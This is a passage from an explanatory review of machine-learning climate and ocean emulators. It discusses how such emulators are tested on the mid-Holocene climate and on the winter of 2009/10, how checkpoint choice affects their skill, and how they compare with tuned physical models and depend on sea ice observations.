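Van Loon and colleagues then combined the map with sea temperatures observed since 1870 to reconstruct the planet's response to historical warming. A warmer planet should radiate more energy to space, but the reconstruction from ACE2 showed no such trend. When they ran ACE2 over the observed ocean, it also failed to match ERA5's radiation from year to year, even in its training years. ERA5 also misses the observed trend in the energy balance. ACE2 conserves moisture but not energy, and Van Loon and colleagues suspect that an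 emulator needs a closed energy budget for this task.

An older version of ACE shows why a single good score can mislead. It was trained on output from a weather model that does not balance its energy budget, and its map was noisy, with the wrong sign in places. When Van Loon and colleagues used only the warm patches, its historical reconstruction still looked comparable to those of the physical models, possibly because errors in different regions cancelled. If they had checked only the global total, they might have ranked it above the newer ACE2.

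### An ocean emulator in the climate of 6,000 years ago

No one knows the exact right answer for a uniformly warmer ocean, but a test within a single physical model avoids this problem. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) uses two simulations from the physical model CESM2, one of the preindustrial climate and one of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago.

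The mid-Holocene and pre-industrial climates differ mainly because of the Earth's orbit, which changed how sunlight was distributed over the seasons and latitudes. Carbon dioxide was also slightly lower in the mid-Holocene, at 264 parts per million instead of 284. The patterns of wind and surface heating differ, but the values stay in a similar range. In any region, at most 0.01% of mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities fall outside the pre-industrial range, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of warming from rising carbon dioxide. The test is therefore out of sample but not out of distribution. If an emulator fails it, there is little reason to trust that emulator in a warmer climate.

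Subel and Zanna trained a network with about 85 million parameters on 3,500 months of the pre-industrial simulation. It predicts temperature and salinity at all depths one month ahead, given the heat entering the surface, the wind stress and the sunlight. They then ran it with inputs from the mid-Holocene simulation and compared the resulting change in the ocean with the change in CESM2. They also trained a second emulator on the mid-Holocene simulation and tested it with pre-industrial inputs.

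Persistence and climatology are useless baselines here because both predict no change between the two climates. Subel and Zanna instead used a linear regression that estimates the ocean at each point from the heat and wind directly above it, and a network of the same design as the emulator that receives the surface inputs but not the ocean's previous state. Neither uses the ocean's past state, so any skill that only the emulator shows must come from following the ocean's evolution.

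| Correlation with CESM2's change | Emulator | Linear regression | Network without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal temperature range, Pacific, top 500 m | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Strength of temperature variability, top 200 m | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Average temperature, tropical Pacific, top 1,000 m | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Average temperature, Atlantic, top 150 m | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

The emulator clearly learned something about the seasons and about variability that surface conditions alone do not reveal. For average temperature, the network without memory did about as well as the emulator or better. In the Southern Ocean, even the linear regression matched the emulator, scoring 0.61 to the emulator's 0.59. The emulator did better there on the strength and depth of the change. It recovered 46% of the true amplitude, compared with 27% for the regression, and placed the change at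 an average depth of about 340 m, compared with 440 m in CESM2 and 260 m for the regression.

The El Niño index shows why the baselines are useful. The emulator's index had a correlation above 0.98 with CESM2's in both climates, but the local regression reached 0.90. The surface heat flux comes from a simulation in which the El Niño had already happened, so it contains much of the information needed to reproduce the index. Using it to drive an ocean emulator is like running an atmospheric emulator over observed sea temperatures.

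The failures were mostly in slow processes. Below 200 m, the pre-industrial emulator's global pattern of change had a correlation of 0.01 with the true pattern. The emulator missed the gradual cooling of the deep ocean and produced warming in the North Pacific that CESM2 does not have. The responses to changing each input separately added up almost exactly to the response to changing them all together, with a correlation of 0.99 in the Southern Ocean, so the emulator combines its inputs nearly linearly. Subel and Zanna suspect that this is wrong at high latitudes, where sea ice amplifies changes, but they lack the CESM2 runs needed to check.

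The emulators reproduced CESM2's change in seasonal range less accurately when one of them had to simulate a climate it had not trained on. When each of the two emulators simulated its own training climate, the difference between their simulations matched CESM2's change with a correlation of 0.99 and 103% of the amplitude. When the pre-industrial emulator simulated both climates, the correlation was 0.87 and the amplitude 66%.

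Skill also depended heavily on the choice of checkpoint. Most checkpoints had errors between 0.18 and 0.36 °C on held-out data from the climate they were trained on, but their skill at predicting change varied much more. During about the first fifty passes through the data, the correlation for the Pacific's average change ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 in one training run and from 0.64 to 0.70 in another that differed only in its random seed. For the Atlantic, the ranges were 0.03 to 0.38 and 0.17 to 0.33. With further training, the average correlations fell to 0.21 and 0.12 in the Pacific and slightly below zero in the Atlantic.

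Test error in the training climate did not reliably identify the better checkpoints. Across the four emulators, its rank correlation with skill in the new climate ranged from +0.1 to +0.9 for the Pacific and from −0.5 to +0.7 for the Atlantic. Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the lowest error, which here could have selected an emulator with almost no skill in the new climate. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in two training runs with nearly equal average errors, only one of which had a plausible El Niño.

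Subel and Zanna discovered the collapse by looking at the test itself and then chose an earlier checkpoint. This would normally inflate the published result, but here the effect was small because the checkpoint they present has the lowest correlation in its range for both the Pacific and the Atlantic. The experiment is also limited to one physical model and one network design, and it provides no direct evidence about forecasts for a particular season.

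### The winter of 2009/10

Emulators can also be tested on rare events in the real climate, such as the winter of 2009/10, when the NAO was extremely negative and northern Europe was cold. According to *Seasonal forecasts of northern hemisphere winter 2009/10* (2012), that winter had both a strong El Niño and easterly winds high above the equator, part of the quasi-biennial oscillation. Together, these conditions make sudden stratospheric warmings more likely, and such warmings tend to push the NAO towards its negative phase.

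The Met Office's physical system of the time, GloSea4, predicted a negative NAO in forecasts from September, October and November 2009. A second version, which simulated the stratosphere better, gave a stronger signal. In the later hindcasts that Antonio and colleagues examined, SEAS5 predicted an NAO close to zero. GenCast predicted an unusually negative NAO with both sets of ocean conditions, and a more negative one with the observed set.

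ACE2 forecast the winter of 2009/10 less well than GenCast did. Kent and colleagues at the Met Office treat its forecast as a sign that the model may not capture extreme seasons beyond its training data. That winter was outside ACE2's training years, which Van Loon and colleagues list as 1940–1995, 2011–2019 and 2021–2022. Bretherton's "1940 to 2020" therefore appears to give only the outer limits. On Van Loon's list, 14 of the 23 winters in the Met Office test lay entirely outside the training data, which makes ACE2's overall NAO score more credible. GenCast's training data included 2009/10, so its better forecast could reflect a better model or memorization of that winter.

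The statistical model in *State-space modeling of intra-seasonal persistence in daily climate indices* (2018) estimates the winter NAO from its behaviour in November. It missed 2009/10 because the index became unusually negative only in mid-December, so the November data held no signal. The neural network in *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature* (2026) relies heavily on sea surface temperatures in the equatorial Pacific, and its response appears to be weaker in years when the NAO is negative.

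Sorting the systems into those that passed and those that failed would establish little. Suppose that a system's forecasts have a true correlation of 0.4 with the NAO, and that a winter turns out 2.5 standard deviations below normal. Measured in standard deviations of the system's own forecasts, its forecast for that winter will be −1.0 on average, with a scatter of about 0.9. It will be below −1.0 in half of such winters, compared with 16% for a system with no skill. A forecast below −1.0 is therefore about three times as likely from the skilful system, which is some evidence of skill, but not much.

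A miss is also weaker evidence than it looks. The skilful system would give a forecast milder than −0.5 about 29% of the time, so SEAS5's value near zero is compatible with useful skill. The results do not divide by type of system either, since one physical and one learned system gave a clear signal and the other two did not. Researchers also chose this winter because it was extreme, so a system that often forecast strongly negative winters would do well in this case and badly in ordinary years.

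### Tuned physical models and unobserved climates

Emulators are usually judged on unobserved climates by how well they agree with a physical model, but this standard can fairly be questioned. Physical models contain adjustable parameters for clouds and other unresolved processes, and modellers commonly tune these parameters until the planet's energy balance looks realistic. Van Loon and colleagues point out that the models still have trouble with clouds and fail to reproduce the observed patterns of surface warming and rainfall. The models also disagree about how the energy balance responds to local warming. Because the true response is unknown, Van Loon and colleagues see no reason to trust physical models over the emulator ACE2 in advance.

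Antarctic sea ice is an example of a fault in physical models. It expanded for the first 35 years of the satellite record and has dropped to record lows in the past ten. Some researchers had argued that this decline brings the observed trend closer to the modelled one. Roach and Polvani (2026), in *Persistent Antarctic Sea Ice Biases in CMIP6 Models*, find that the biases remain despite the decline.

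The case for physical models is that the laws they use, including conservation of energy, the dependence of water vapour on temperature and the equations of motion, hold in any climate. The relationships a network learns from reanalysis may not hold in a warmer climate, and three of AIMIP's learned models wrongly cooled the land. AIMIP included only one physical model, which did not make this error.

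This argument is strongest for large-scale temperature and weaker for anything that depends on clouds, because the cloud parameters were fitted to the present climate. The AIMIP results also do not show that explicit equations are necessary. NeuralGCM, which has a conventional solver for the large-scale flow, and DLESyM, which has none, both responded plausibly to the warmed ocean. Two models are too few to settle the question, but they suggest testing each emulator individually on warmed oceans, since its type does not predict how it will respond.

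Past climates can supply some of the missing observations. *Winter sea ice loss may be underestimated* (Alaska Native News, 2026) describes a study that used evidence from the warmer Arctic of 6,000 years ago to correct climate models. The study concluded that future Arctic winter sea ice will probably shrink by about a million square kilometres more than previously thought. This result counts against uncorrected physical models and shows a way to check both physical models and learned emulators against evidence from past climates instead of another model. However, the evidence is indirect, and orbital changes caused the earlier warmth, so it is an imperfect match for greenhouse warming.

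### New observations for learned forecasts

If the observing network shrank, a physical model would keep its equations, although its forecasts would start from poorer initial states. A learned model needs observations for training and testing as well as for its starting state. The supply is weakest for sea ice. In *Reliable AI Sea Ice Forecasts Depend on Sustained Observations*, Eayrs, Labe and colleagues (2026) write that dedicated AI systems for sea ice barely existed a decade ago and now number in the dozens. These systems forecast from days to seasons ahead at both poles, and some run in minutes on a laptop. They add that the observations needed to build and test the systems remain sparse, and that "speed and skill are not the same as trustworthiness". In 2025 researchers formed an international working group, ORCAS, to work out which observations these systems need.

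Antarctic sea ice mostly expanded over the 35 years of satellite data up to 2014, about when AIMIP's training period ends, and then declined. A network trained on those years to forecast the ice would have been tested entirely on the decline. AIMIP's models avoided this problem because the organisers supplied the observed ice. A forecaster would have had to notice the change in new measurements and retrain the network on them, which requires continued monitoring.
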